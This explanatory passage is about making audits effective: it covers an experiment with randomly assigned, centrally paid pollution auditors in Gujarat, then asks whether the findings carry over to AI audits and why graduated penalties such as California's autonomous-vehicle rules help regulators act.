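Audits can reduce non-compliance if the auditor has reason to tell the truth. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more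 if their readings were accurate.

These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth and punish serious violations. New York's hiring law lacks most of these features, since employers choose and pay their own auditors and decide whether they need one.

The result is less certain to carry over to AI. Auditors in Gujarat measured known pollutants against fixed limits, and an inspector could repeat a reading at the same chimney. An AI audit involves more judgement, and the company controls much of the data. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly, and recommends that regulators care more about substantive accountability than about whether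 companies complete the required procedures. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews and only two were controlled experiments, so there is little direct evidence about which rules change what companies do.

Regulators also need penalties they are willing to use. A regulator that can only revoke a permit might hesitate to shut down a business over a moderate problem. California's new rules for autonomous vehicles let the state limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. These smaller penalties allow the state to act sooner, and they give the company a reason to fix the fault and regain the lost revenue.
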